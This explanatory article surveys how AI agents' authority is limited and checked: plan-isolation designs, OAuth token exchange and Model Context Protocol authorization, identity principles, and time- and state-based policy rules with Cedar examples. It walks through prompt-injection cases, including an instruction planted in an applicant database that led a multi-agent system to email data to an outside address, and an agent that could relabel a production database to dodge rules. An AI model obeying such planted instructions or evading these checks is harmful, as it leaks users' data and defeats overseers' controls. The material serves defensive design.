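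In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried the design on a harder task, operating a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must write a branch in advance for everything that might appear there. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models reach without the restriction.

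An attacker could still influence which branch ran. For instance, an advertisement designed to look like a cookie notice could trigger the branch for dismissing such notices and take the agent to a malicious website. Policies on data help little here, because a click at the same coordinates might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. So even a plan fixed completely in advance may be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the system.

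Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The agent first receives limited permission to look around, since choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. It then looks for a plan that fits its current permissions, and asks for more only if it can't find one.

Staging doesn't help when the task requires the same authority that can cause the damage. An agent that must delete records needs the right to delete them. If last night's backup failed, even a token that grants only that right permits an irreversible loss, unless its author thought to include a caveat about backups.

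### What gets lost on the way to the tool

A correct grant can also lose its limits before it reaches the service that acts on it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the system's policy records both the content and the recipient. But the credential the system then issues for the mail service carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the credential is genuine and will then deliver any text to anyone.

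Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the policy the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E* gives everything those controls allow, α translates this into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. The general credential allows a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦*P*⟧, so the implementation fails the test even if the agent never sends one.

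One repair is to put the missing limits in the credential as caveats that the mail service understands. Another is to check the recipient before the call reaches the mail service, as a Progent rule can. Neither helps much if the tool changes. A tool that starts forwarding its data to an outside company may keep the same name and accept the same arguments, so every existing rule still allows it. Zhou and Zhang propose giving each tool a description of its possible effects, which someone would have to keep up to date.

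Limits can also be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore trusted text that CaMeL had tagged as untrusted, and it emailed the data to the outside address.

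In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with a version that passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The tests ran CaMeL without any data policies, so a rule about who may read applicant records might also have stopped the email.

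### Shorter lives and smaller plans

A token is evidence of what somebody granted, but the grant may since have been used up or withdrawn. Defenders of fixed authority reply that tokens can be very short-lived. Birgisson and colleagues note that macaroons take so little computation to create that they may last only seconds, so a freeze that begins at noon would stop a deletion almost at once. This works only if the issuer checks the calendar before renewing the token, in which case the decision still uses runtime context, but when the token is issued rather than when it is used.

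Single-use tokens similarly depend on a record outside the token. They stop an agent from repeating a deletion, but only if the service has recorded the first use. Two agents that each hold a single-use token can also exceed a limit that the user meant them to share.

The other reply is to choose a plan that needs less authority. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfect method for trimming permissions can leave an agent with too many, if it starts from an intrusive plan. In their report-writing example, every permission for the hosted analysis service may be essential to the plan that uses it, yet the local plan needs none of them. They would have the agent look for a plan π such that

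π ∈ Π*q*(*g*) and *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here Π*q*(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve the goal *g* to an acceptable quality *q*, *A*(π) is the authority a plan requires, and *G* is the authority the agent already holds. Sometimes neither of two plans is clearly better, as when one reads more sensitive files locally and the other discloses fewer to an outsider. In such cases they suggest presenting both plans, with the authority each requires.

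Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the planning model's whole program against a set of rules before any tool runs. For example, a rule can forbid disconnecting a computer from the network without the incident team's approval. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

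For the customer records, a plan that requires less authority might move the inactive rows to an archive from which staff could restore them. The agent would then not need permission to delete anything permanently, and a failed backup or an absent engineer would matter much less. Archiving is enough if the company only wants a tidier table, but if the company has a legal duty to erase the data, the agent needs the dangerous permission to delete it permanently.

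## Deciding by who is acting and for whom

An agent with permission to erase customer records shouldn't do so for everyone who asks. The company might accept the request from its database administrator but not from a trainee, and might trust one agent with the job but not another. People who want policies to use runtime context usually start with identity, because companies already run login systems and staff directories.

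### Four parties to one request

Suppose the administrator, J. Silva, types the deletion order into a chat application. The application runs the operations agent, which asks a checking agent to confirm which accounts are inactive. Silva is allowed to delete customer and payment records. The company has approved the operations agent for customer records only, and the checking agent only needs to read them. The company may also want to forbid anyone from deleting records through the chat application, because it runs on staff laptops.

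A system that records a single identity loses most of the information about who is acting and for whom. Help Net Security's *Your IAM was built for humans, AI agents don't care*, an article promoting a Curity product, argues that most identity systems can track only one party, although an agent working for a user always involves at least two. Agents also often run on shared or borrowed credentials. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, that makes it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority.

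### Whose name goes on the request

The simplest approach is for the agent to borrow the user's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The service can't distinguish the agent from the user within the rights the token covers. Existing services need no changes, and the agent can't do anything the user couldn't do. This may be enough for a personal assistant on its owner's laptop.

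Others, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), want the agent to have its own identity and to act for the user under a recorded delegation. The company can then give the agent fewer rights than the user has and suspend the agent without locking the user out.

A Help Net Security article proposes basing the decision on the application instead, because users always send requests through one. It recommends that the company define what each application may do, and what it may do for a given user. The agent gets a token for one action, and its authorization ends when the task does. The article opposes registering agents in a directory like employees, because some exist for only seconds and would leave orphaned entries for someone to review.

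These choices lead to different log entries, and to different results if Silva's contract ended yesterday:

| Identity on the request | Log entry | What happens after the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| User's only | j.silva deleted 412 rows | Closing her account stops new logins, but an earlier token may still work |
| Agent's only | operations-agent deleted 412 rows | The deletion goes ahead, because the agent's account is still open |
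| Agent's, with a delegation | operations-agent deleted 412 rows for j.silva | The service can refuse, if it checks whether the delegation is still valid |
| Application's, for a given user | chat-app deleted 412 rows for j.silva, task 4471 | A new task needs a new token, which the login system can refuse |

An investigator can't tell whether Silva ran the deletion herself if the log has only the user's name, or who ordered it if the log has only the agent's. The last two designs both record the user and the software, so they are more alike than the argument between their supporters suggests. They differ mainly over whether an agent needs a lasting entry in a directory.

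None of the four designs guarantees a refusal once the contract has ended. Jones and colleagues explain that when software exchanges one token for another, the new token has no tight link to the old one. The login system can also issue a refresh token, which lets software obtain further access after the original credential is no longer valid. This helps with overnight jobs, but it could also keep a former contractor's agent running.

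*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority, each time it is used, against the same current record that governs the organisation's human delegates. The protocol also reserves part of any shared limit before it issues a single-use credential, so two agents can't both use the same allowance. The record itself may be out of date, which is a separate problem covered later with revocation during a task.

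### Scopes and token exchange

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you approve an application's request to read your calendar. Once you approve, an authorization server issues a token, which the application presents to the calendar service. Each token has scopes, which are short labels such as "files:read" for the kinds of access it allows.

Scopes can cover more than they appear to. Jones and colleagues define the rights that an application requests as every scope at every target service:

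requested rights = scopes × services

An agent that requests "read" and "delete" on the customer and payment databases is requesting four rights, including the right to delete payments, even if it only needs to read them.

Token exchange can record who is acting for whom. The agent's software sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Silva, and an actor token, which represents the agent. Silva's token may contain a "may_act" entry that names the agent as eligible to act for her. The server validates both tokens and, if its policy allows, issues a new one that names both Silva and the agent. If the software sends only the subject token, the new token can only let the agent impersonate Silva.

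After the operations agent has passed part of the job to the checking agent, the new token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "exp": 1791300600,
  "scope": "customers:read",
  "sub": "j.silva",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
  }
}
```

"iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 15:30 UTC on Tuesday 6 October 2026. "sub" is the person the agents act for. The outer "act" entry is the current actor, and the entry nested inside it is the previous agent.

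Under the standard, the database may base its decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so the database can't refuse this request on the ground that the operations agent should never have been involved. The authorization server has to do any narrowing when it issues each token.

Two draft standards try to fill the gaps. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors, and define six ways to do it. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) wants different kinds of token to record delegation consistently. His draft identifies the user in "sub", the agent in "act" and the application in a separate field, "client_id".

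### Proving which program is running

An actor token is useful only if the agent can prove its identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE, a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads (running programs), as one option. Its companion software, SPIRE, supports attestation, which checks evidence about a program before issuing its identity. This is safer than a password in a configuration file, which works for anyone who copies it.

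Workload identity doesn't show whose request the program is handling. If one process runs the operations agent for twenty employees, it has the same workload identity for all of them, so the request still needs a subject token to identify Silva.

Tools can have identities too. Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, a scheme in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition, including the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition requires a new signature, but the signature doesn't cover what the tool does when it runs.

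### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits. The current rules, in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), apply OAuth to tool calls over the web.

The agent's software, called the client, first calls a tool server without a token. The server rejects the request and normally lists the scopes it requires. The client then sends the user to an authorization server and, after the user approves, receives a token for that tool server only. The client must attach the token to every request, and the tool server must check that the token was issued for that server.

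If a later call needs more access, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. An agent's permissions therefore tend to grow as it works, although the authorization server can refuse an increase or ask the user about it. Progent, by contrast, widens a policy only with approval and lets it shrink automatically.

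The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a tool server from passing the client's token to another service. The server has to obtain a separate token. The other service's logs may then show the tool server as the caller, so an investigator can trace the request back to Silva only if the new token also names her.

The protocol makes authorization optional. Tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead, which may mean whatever login a developer has stored. The specification defines roles for the client, the tool server and the authorization server, but none for a sub-agent or for an agent separate from its application. Zhou and Zhang call the protocol's scopes coarse-grained compared with research systems that tie authority to particular operations.

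Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds that the July revision adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts and mostly makes existing relationships explicit, for example by requiring clients to check which authorization server sent a response. He also expects refresh tokens to matter more with agents, which may continue working long after the user has left. This is convenient, but it becomes a problem if an agent can keep working after the user's contract ends.

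The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, describes dividing the work between two servers. The authorization server establishes who the requester is and what access they were granted. The tool server checks the token and then applies its own local policy, which could take other facts into account, such as whether a change freeze is in effect.

### The intersection rule over two delegations

With several parties involved, somebody has to decide how their rights combine. The cautious rule is that an agent acting for a user has only the rights that the user holds, the agent holds and the delegation includes. Let *U* be the user's rights, *A*₁ the operations agent's and *D*₁ what the user delegates. The agent's effective rights are

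*E*₁ = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *D*₁

When it delegates *D*₂ to the checking agent, whose own rights are *A*₂, the result is

*E*₂ = *E*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *D*₂

Here is the calculation for five rights:

| Right | *U* | *A*₁ | *D*₁ | *E*₁ | *A*₂ | *D*₂ | *E*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Delete inactive customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | Yes | No | **No** |
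| Delete payments | Yes | No | No | **No** | No | No | **No** |
| Email customers | Yes | No | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Read the backup log | No | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes | **No** |

In this chain, the checking agent can only read customer records. Both it and Silva normally have permission to send email, but the operations agent between them doesn't, so it can't pass that permission on. Silva would have to delegate it to the checking agent directly. Since *E*₂ ⊆ *E*₁ ⊆ *U*, adding more agents can never increase what the chain may do. If Silva's contract ends, *U* becomes empty, and so do *E*₁ and *E*₂, provided the system recalculates them. A token issued before the contract ended would still contain the old permissions.

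This avoids the problem Karp and colleagues found in services that combine the permissions of everyone in the chain. But the rule can also block useful checks. In the last row, the company would probably like the agent to read the backup log before deleting anything, but the rule forbids it because Silva can't read the log herself.

Hardy's compiler would have had the same problem. The intersection rule would have protected the billing records, since the user had no right to overwrite them, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics file. The compiler needed its own authority to write that file and the user's authority to write the output file the user named.

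An agent has to mark each call as made for the user or for itself. A capability does this automatically, because it names the resource along with the right to use it. If the agent marks the calls itself, an injected instruction could cause it to use its own authority for something the user isn't allowed to do. The rights it can use in its own name should therefore be few and fairly harmless, such as reading the backup log.

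### Making a delegation verifiable

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the usual login token. The agent token identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It should also include conditions such as an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked the token.

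In one of their examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as able to do everything a physician can. The agent can't process video, so it bases its diagnosis on the text records alone, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it hasn't used all the information. If the agent's token had described this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

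South and colleagues put the firm limits on resources, such as folders and databases, because people can list resources more easily than tasks. A user might write that the agent can edit one project's folders but must stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user reviews. Every later check depends on this translation, but South and colleagues leave testing how well models do it to future work.

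In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier proposals for agent identity as purely theoretical and present a system they built and tested. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes how it works. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write a contact policy that specifies which agents may reach theirs and for how long. To contact another agent, an agent looks it up through the Provider and gets a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Once the token expires, the agent that initiated contact has to go back to the Provider.

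Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents in different parts of the world and with several language models, and report minimal overhead and no effect on the agents' task performance. As Zhou and Zhang note, SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. A contact policy alone wouldn't have stopped the attack on Peters-Gill and colleagues' three agents, because the agent that forwarded the planted instruction was a legitimate contact.

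The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, sets out an agenda for the remaining problems, which include delegation through changing networks of agents, authority that must last while an agent works in the background, and agents that act for several users at once.

When an assistant has several users, it's unclear whose rights *U* should contain in the intersection rule. Suppose Silva and a trainee share an assistant in a group chat. If *U* contains only the rights they have in common, Silva can't use the assistant for her own job. If it contains the rights of whoever asked, the assistant may answer Silva by posting figures the trainee isn't allowed to see. Using the requester's rights for the action and the rights the whole group shares for the reply would solve this example, but the system would then need to track where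 the answer goes.

NIST has started turning these ideas into guidance. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how an agent should prove its authority, how to handle work "on behalf of" someone, and how to define least privilege when nobody can predict which actions the agent will need. The paper drew more than 600 responses. The planned project will start with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are probably harder to identify.

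On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it serves, and investigators should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November, still describes the demonstration project as planned. A practical guide is to follow.

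### Copies that share a credential or last for seconds

Each program doing a particular job for somebody needs its own identity. The name of its language model isn't enough to identify it, because two rival companies can run agents on the same model. Zhou and Zhang note that even tasks sharing one model can differ in identity and permissions.

Suppose the company runs fifty copies of the operations agent on one credential. If one copy deletes the wrong rows, the log won't show which copy did. Revoking the credential stops all fifty, including those halfway through useful work. The database also can't enforce a limit of one hundred deletions per agent, because it can't distinguish fifty agents deleting two rows each from one agent deleting a hundred.

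A permanent directory entry for every copy would fix this but create the clutter that Help Net Security objects to. Booth and colleagues asked in their concept paper whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should last only for a task. The company could use both kinds by registering the operations agent once, with an owner and a maximum set of rights, and then issuing each copy a short-lived token containing the copy's number, task and user. In the intersection rule, the registration supplies *A* and the token supplies *D*. The company can still trace a copy that lasts three seconds to whoever launched it, as long as the log lasts longer than the copy.

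### When everyone is who they claim to be

An identity check shows who asked for an action, but the action may still be wrong. Of the five variants of the deletion request, the check catches only the expired contract. During a change freeze, after a failed backup or at 02:30 with nobody on call, Silva and the agent are still who they claim to be, and her delegation is genuine. If the outsider's ticket has misled the agent into marking live accounts as inactive, the order to delete them still comes from Silva. An identity check can also miss a thief with a stolen token, because the requests look legitimate to the server, according to the Model Context Protocol's security rules.

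Payment systems can use signatures to verify an agent's identity or a user's authorization. According to *Provable Authority*, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates an agent to a merchant. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by expressing the user's authorization as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so the agent can't use approval for one purchase to make a different one.

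Silva could similarly sign the exact list of records to delete, but if the list already included live accounts and she didn't notice, she would approve their deletion too.

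## Deciding by the time and the state of the system

A company that starts a change freeze at noon wants deletions to stop at noon, even by those who have permission to make them. If it withdrew everyone's permission for the freeze, somebody would have to find every grant, including tokens already in use, and later restore each one correctly. Attribute-based access control avoids this work because the decision point checks each request against rules about the properties of the principal, action, resource and environment. The company writes the freeze rule once and then only has to keep the freeze calendar up to date.

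Hu and colleagues show how such rules can become more precise. A coarse rule lets all employees read a file, a finer one lets only those working on project A read it, and a still finer one limits them to office hours. With an access list, the file's owner considers the circumstances only when adding a name. If nobody revisits that decision, people accumulate permissions they no longer need.

Checking at each request matters more for agents, because one task can involve hundreds of calls and a freeze can begin halfway through. The clock, the change calendar and the backup log are outside the conversation, so an injected instruction can't alter them unless the agent has permission to edit them. Ordinary code applies the rule, so the same values always give the same answer.

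### From timetabled roles to zero trust

Role-based access control, the usual method in large organisations, gives permissions to job functions, called roles, and assigns people to them. *TRBAC* (2001), by Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, added the ability to enable and disable roles at set times. In one of its examples, a company's part-time staff may work only from 9 am to 1 pm on working days, so the system enables their role only during those hours. The paper's definition of a user already included "an autonomous agent."

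Roles can also depend on each other through triggers, which have the form

*E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ → *p*:*E* after Δ*t*

When the events *E*₁ to *E*ₙ occur and the conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₖ hold, the system carries out the action *E*, which enables or disables a role, with priority *p* after a delay of Δ*t*. In a hospital, enabling the night doctor's role also enables the night nurse's. The role for nurses in training is enabled two hours after the day nurses' role, because the day nurses have urgent work to do first. If two instructions conflict, the one with the higher priority takes precedence, and if their priorities are equal, the role is disabled. A security officer can override the whole timetable in an emergency.

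The same mechanism could handle the deletion request at 02:30. One trigger would enable the operations agent's deletion role when an engineer's on-call role begins, and another would disable it when the engineer's shift ends. However, the events and conditions in these triggers can refer only to roles, so a failed backup has no effect unless somebody translates it into a role change. Joshi, Bertino and colleagues also point out in *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* that the original model constrained only the enabling of roles, and they propose a more general one.

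The NIST guide by Hu and colleagues gave US agencies a common definition of attribute-based access control, in which a decision can directly use the circumstances of a request. The guide calls these circumstances environment conditions, such as time, location, threat level and temperature. Nobody assigns them as a personnel office assigns a job title, so the system has to detect them. The guide says they should be tamper-proof and available wherever a rule uses them.

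Environment conditions also prevent what the guide calls role explosion. If a company used roles alone to express whether a freeze is in effect, a recent backup exists and an engineer is on call, every job could need up to 2³ = 8 versions of its role, because each condition is either true or false. With ten such conditions, the maximum is 1,024.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, another NIST guide, extended the approach to a company's whole network. A request is no longer trusted just because it comes from inside the office network. NIST's second draft of the guide describes this as a response to remote workers and cloud services, which lie outside any boundary the company owns. Under the guide's fourth principle, as quoted in *NIST's Zero Trust Tenets Unpacked (Part 2)*, access depends on a changing policy based on the observable state of the requester's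 identity, application and device, and the policy may also include behaviour and environment. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) describes checking the device's health and the resource's sensitivity at the time of access, and continuing to assess the risk afterwards.

The second draft places authorization before the user or device connects to a resource. An agent checked only then might connect to the database at eleven and still be deleting rows when the freeze begins at noon. Amazon's product checks every tool call. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the policies are outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without asking the agent's developers to do anything.

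### Working hours for something that never sleeps

Companies restrict people's access to working hours because staff normally act during those hours, so a login at three in the morning may mean that somebody has stolen a password. Another reason is that colleagues are around to notice a mistake and undo it. Oracle's *Restricting Access to Resources Based on Time Frame* similarly says that the restriction lowers the risk of an attacker making changes when nobody is likely to notice.

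The first reason is much weaker for agents, because companies often use them so that work continues overnight. A deletion at 02:30 isn't suspicious if the operations agent runs every night. But the engineers are still asleep then, so nobody is available to undo a mistake.

In Bedrock AgentCore, a Cedar policy can read the current time from a value called `context.system.now`. Adapted from an example in AWS's documentation to a company in New York that works from nine to five, the rule for deletions would be:

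```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DatabaseTarget___delete_records",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111122223333:gateway/operations"
)
when {
  duration("14h") <= context.system.now.toTime() &&
  context.system.now.toTime() <= duration("22h")
};
```

The function `toTime()` extracts the time of day. The hours are 14 and 22 because the policy engine works only in UTC, the world's reference time, and can't convert between time zones. AWS tells authors to convert their local hours before they write the policy. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter, so the rule is correct then. In summer the city is only four hours behind:

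| Season in New York | Deletions allowed from | Deletions allowed until |
|---|---|---|
| Winter (UTC − 5) | 09:00 | 17:00 |
| Summer (UTC − 4) | 10:00 | 18:00 |

For about eight months of the year, the rule therefore refuses deletions during the first hour of the working day and permits them for an hour after it ends. Somebody will probably complain about the morning refusals, but the extra hour in the evening could go unnoticed for years. The rule also applies at weekends and on public holidays, because it tests only the time of day.

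AWS's documentation shows how to combine daily hours with a range of dates, so two policies could handle the seasonal clock change. One could cover the winter, from 1 November 2026 to 14 March 2027, and the other the summer, with the hours moved back to 13:00 and 21:00 UTC. Someone would have to update the dates every year. AWS also offers a tool that turns plain-language instructions into Cedar, and advises authors to write "9am to 5pm UTC" instead of "business hours". This makes the instruction unambiguous, but the author still has to do the seasonal conversion.

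Other products work in local time. Turnkey, whose policies control who may sign transactions, lets a customer define a window that opens at 9 am Eastern time on weekdays and lasts eight hours. It uses the standard international time zone database, which includes the dates when clocks change. Waxell's *Time-of-Day Gating Policy* describes a rule that checks the local time before an agent starts a job and again at every model or tool call, so a long job stops when working hours end. This prevents unattended work but could leave a job half finished. Waxell's documentation warns that an empty list of permitted hours allows everything, whereas an administrator might expect it to allow nothing.

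A more direct rule checks whether an engineer is on call. If it gets this from the company's rota, it handles weekends, holidays and clock changes without anyone converting hours, and planned night maintenance can go ahead with an engineer present. A company could also limit the rule to actions that are hard to undo, so the agent can still write reports all night.

Even an engineer at her desk may not be able to help much, because an agent can delete several hundred rows before she reads the first alert. Whether she can undo the damage depends more on having a recent backup than on the time of day.

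### Freezes, incidents and backups

Several kinds of system state could affect the deletion of the inactive customer records:

| State | Where the company records it | Possible effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Change freeze | Change calendar | Refuse until the freeze ends |
| Incident under way | Incident team's log | Refuse unless the deletion is part of the repair |
| Backup status | Backup log | Refuse, or ask a person, if there is no recent good copy |
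| Production or test | Inventory of systems | Relax the checks for a test copy |
| Data classification | Labels set by the data's owner | Require further approval for sensitive records |

An incident can be a reason to widen permissions as well as narrow them. While its servers are failing, the company may want to stop the agent's routine deletions but let it restart the servers, which it normally couldn't do. Bertino and colleagues allowed for this in their hospital example, where the security officer can enable an emergency doctor's role that is otherwise switched off.

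The last two rows of the table describe the resource itself, and Hu and colleagues warn that a requester must not be able to change such labels to influence the decision. An agent that can relabel a production database as a test copy can avoid every rule that treats the two differently. The outsider's ticket exploits the same weakness, because the agent that deletes inactive customer records also had permission to label them inactive. Giving those two permissions to different agents would help, as would a rule about what the agent has already done.

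The change freeze and the failed backup need only one rule. The version below is for a Cedar decision point that the company runs itself:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_records",
  resource == Table::"customers"
)
unless {
  context has now &&
  context has change_freeze &&
  context has last_good_backup &&
  context.change_freeze == false &&
  context.now.durationSince(context.last_good_backup) <= duration("26h")
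};
```

The rule forbids the deletion during a freeze or if the last good backup finished more than 26 hours ago. In Cedar, a forbid policy overrides every permit policy, so the rule also applies to permissions added later. The three `has` tests ensure that the rule forbids the deletion if a value is missing.

Suppose the company backs up the table at one o'clock every morning and the administrator makes her request at three on Tuesday afternoon. If Tuesday's backup succeeded, it is 14 hours old and the deletion can proceed. If it failed, the last good backup is from Monday and is 38 hours old, so the rule blocks the deletion. During a freeze, the rule blocks the deletion regardless of the backup's age. The limit is 26 hours rather than 24 so that a backup that finishes late doesn't cause a false denial, but this also means deletions may continue for up to two hours after a backup fails.

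The company might prefer to ask a person when only the backup is missing. The table's owner may decide that the inactive records aren't worth keeping, but she may have no authority to lift a freeze. To allow for this, the company should split the rule into one for backups and one for freezes, and exempt deletions she has approved from the backup rule.

Someone also has to supply the values that a rule checks. In an example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the rule needs only the user's name and the refund amount, which arrive with the request. The freeze and the backup time don't arrive with the request, so the company's software must fetch them from the calendar and the backup log before it requests a decision.

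People who prefer to fix an agent's authority in advance may object that nobody can now list what the agent is able to do, because the answer changes with the calendar. The worst case, however, is still easy to find. Write *A* for the set of calls that the company's other rules allow, and *A*ᵣ for the set that remains when the system is in state *r*. A forbid policy can only remove calls, so

*A*ᵣ ⊆ *A* for every *r*

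The security team can work out *A* as before, ignoring the calendar and the backups, and know that the agent can never do more than that. If some states add permissions, as an emergency repair mode would, this no longer holds, and the team has to review those states separately.

### A policy service inside the operating system

A rule like this suits a well-defined tool call such as *delete_records*, but some agents operate a whole computer or phone by running commands and pressing buttons. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, an operating-system service for these agents that checks each action against the user's purpose and the current conditions before the agent carries it out.

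The rules come with each application. Its developer writes them in advance or has a language model draft them from the documentation or source code. Harmless functions, such as reading the system time, need no conditions, while the most dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always require the user's confirmation. For everything in between, the rules depend on what the user is trying to do. These are the rules for deleting a file:

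| User's purpose | Conditions for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user mentioned the file, and it isn't critical to the system |
| Tidy up many files at once | The files are confirmed duplicates or outdated versions, and a recent backup exists |

When the user sends a request, a language model in the service chooses the matching purposes from the application's list while the agent starts planning. Before each action, the agent's software tells the service which function it wants to run. The service looks up *P*(*i*), the rules for that function under purpose *i*, and allows the action only if

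∀ *rule* ∈ *P*(*i*): validate(*rule*.constraint, *CV*) = true

*CV* is a record of current values, which the service collects from the user's request, the operating system, the call's arguments and the agent's earlier actions. If any condition fails, the service either asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong so it can try something else.

Collecting every value before every action would be slow, so the service updates them at different rates. It reads stable system settings only when it loads or switches to an application's rules, and updates values from the user's instructions when a new instruction arrives. Before each check, it refreshes fast-changing values such as sensor readings, exact times and the call's arguments.

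CSAgent also addresses a problem that Foerster and colleagues found with plans written in advance: a click at the same place on the screen can log the user in or delete a file. The service identifies the button at that place and the function it triggers, then applies the rules for that function. The developer's tools must first analyse the application's source code, which Gong and colleagues acknowledge could slow adoption.

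They write the rules beforehand because a model that writes them during the task, as in Conseca, may write different ones each time. When they had models repeatedly generate policies for the same functions, with the randomness setting at zero, the average similarity was only about 0.76. The policies' similarity in structure was 0.91, but their similarity in meaning was only 0.60. Rules written in advance are the same on every device, and developers can correct them when users report a wrong decision.

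However, the choice of purpose depends on how a model interprets the conversation. "Delete the customer records marked inactive" could count as tidying up many items, which requires a backup, or as removing items the user has specified, which doesn't. Gong and colleagues argue that a wrong choice usually leads to a refusal, but here it could let the deletion proceed without a backup. It would be safer to require a backup for every large deletion, whatever the purpose.

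Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never lets an unsafe action through, but the proof defines a safe action as one that satisfies CSAgent's policy. If the policy doesn't require a backup before a deletion, a deletion without one counts as safe. They accept that nobody can write completely correct policies and rely on correcting them repeatedly. They report that this closed the remaining gaps in two of their three sets of tests.

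### Who keeps the attributes up to date

Every attribute in a rule creates work for someone. Hu and colleagues want each attribute to have a definition, a list of permitted values and an authority responsible for it, such as the security office for clearances and the personnel office for names. For the deletion rule, someone must record when freezes start and end, and someone must decide what counts as a good backup. Hu and colleagues warn that the cost of building and maintaining such a system may exceed its benefits, and that some people with critical jobs will inevitably be locked out.

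The access decision then depends on people who may not think of themselves as responsible for security. The owner of the database decides who gets in under a simple access list, but under the deletion rule, a project manager who forgets to enter a freeze in the calendar has in effect authorized the deletion. Each new source is also another system that may be unavailable or out of date when the agent makes its request.

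Large sets of attributes are hard to test too. Twenty yes-or-no attributes can produce more than a million combinations. This isn't much of a problem if the rules require every condition to be met, but it becomes one once departments add exceptions.

The usual reply is that a company doesn't need many attributes. Freeze status, the age of the last backup and whether a system is in production might prevent most of the serious accidents, and companies often record all three already. Hu and colleagues similarly say that using fewer attribute sources may improve performance and make security easier to manage, and they recommend starting with resources the organisation already understands and documents well.

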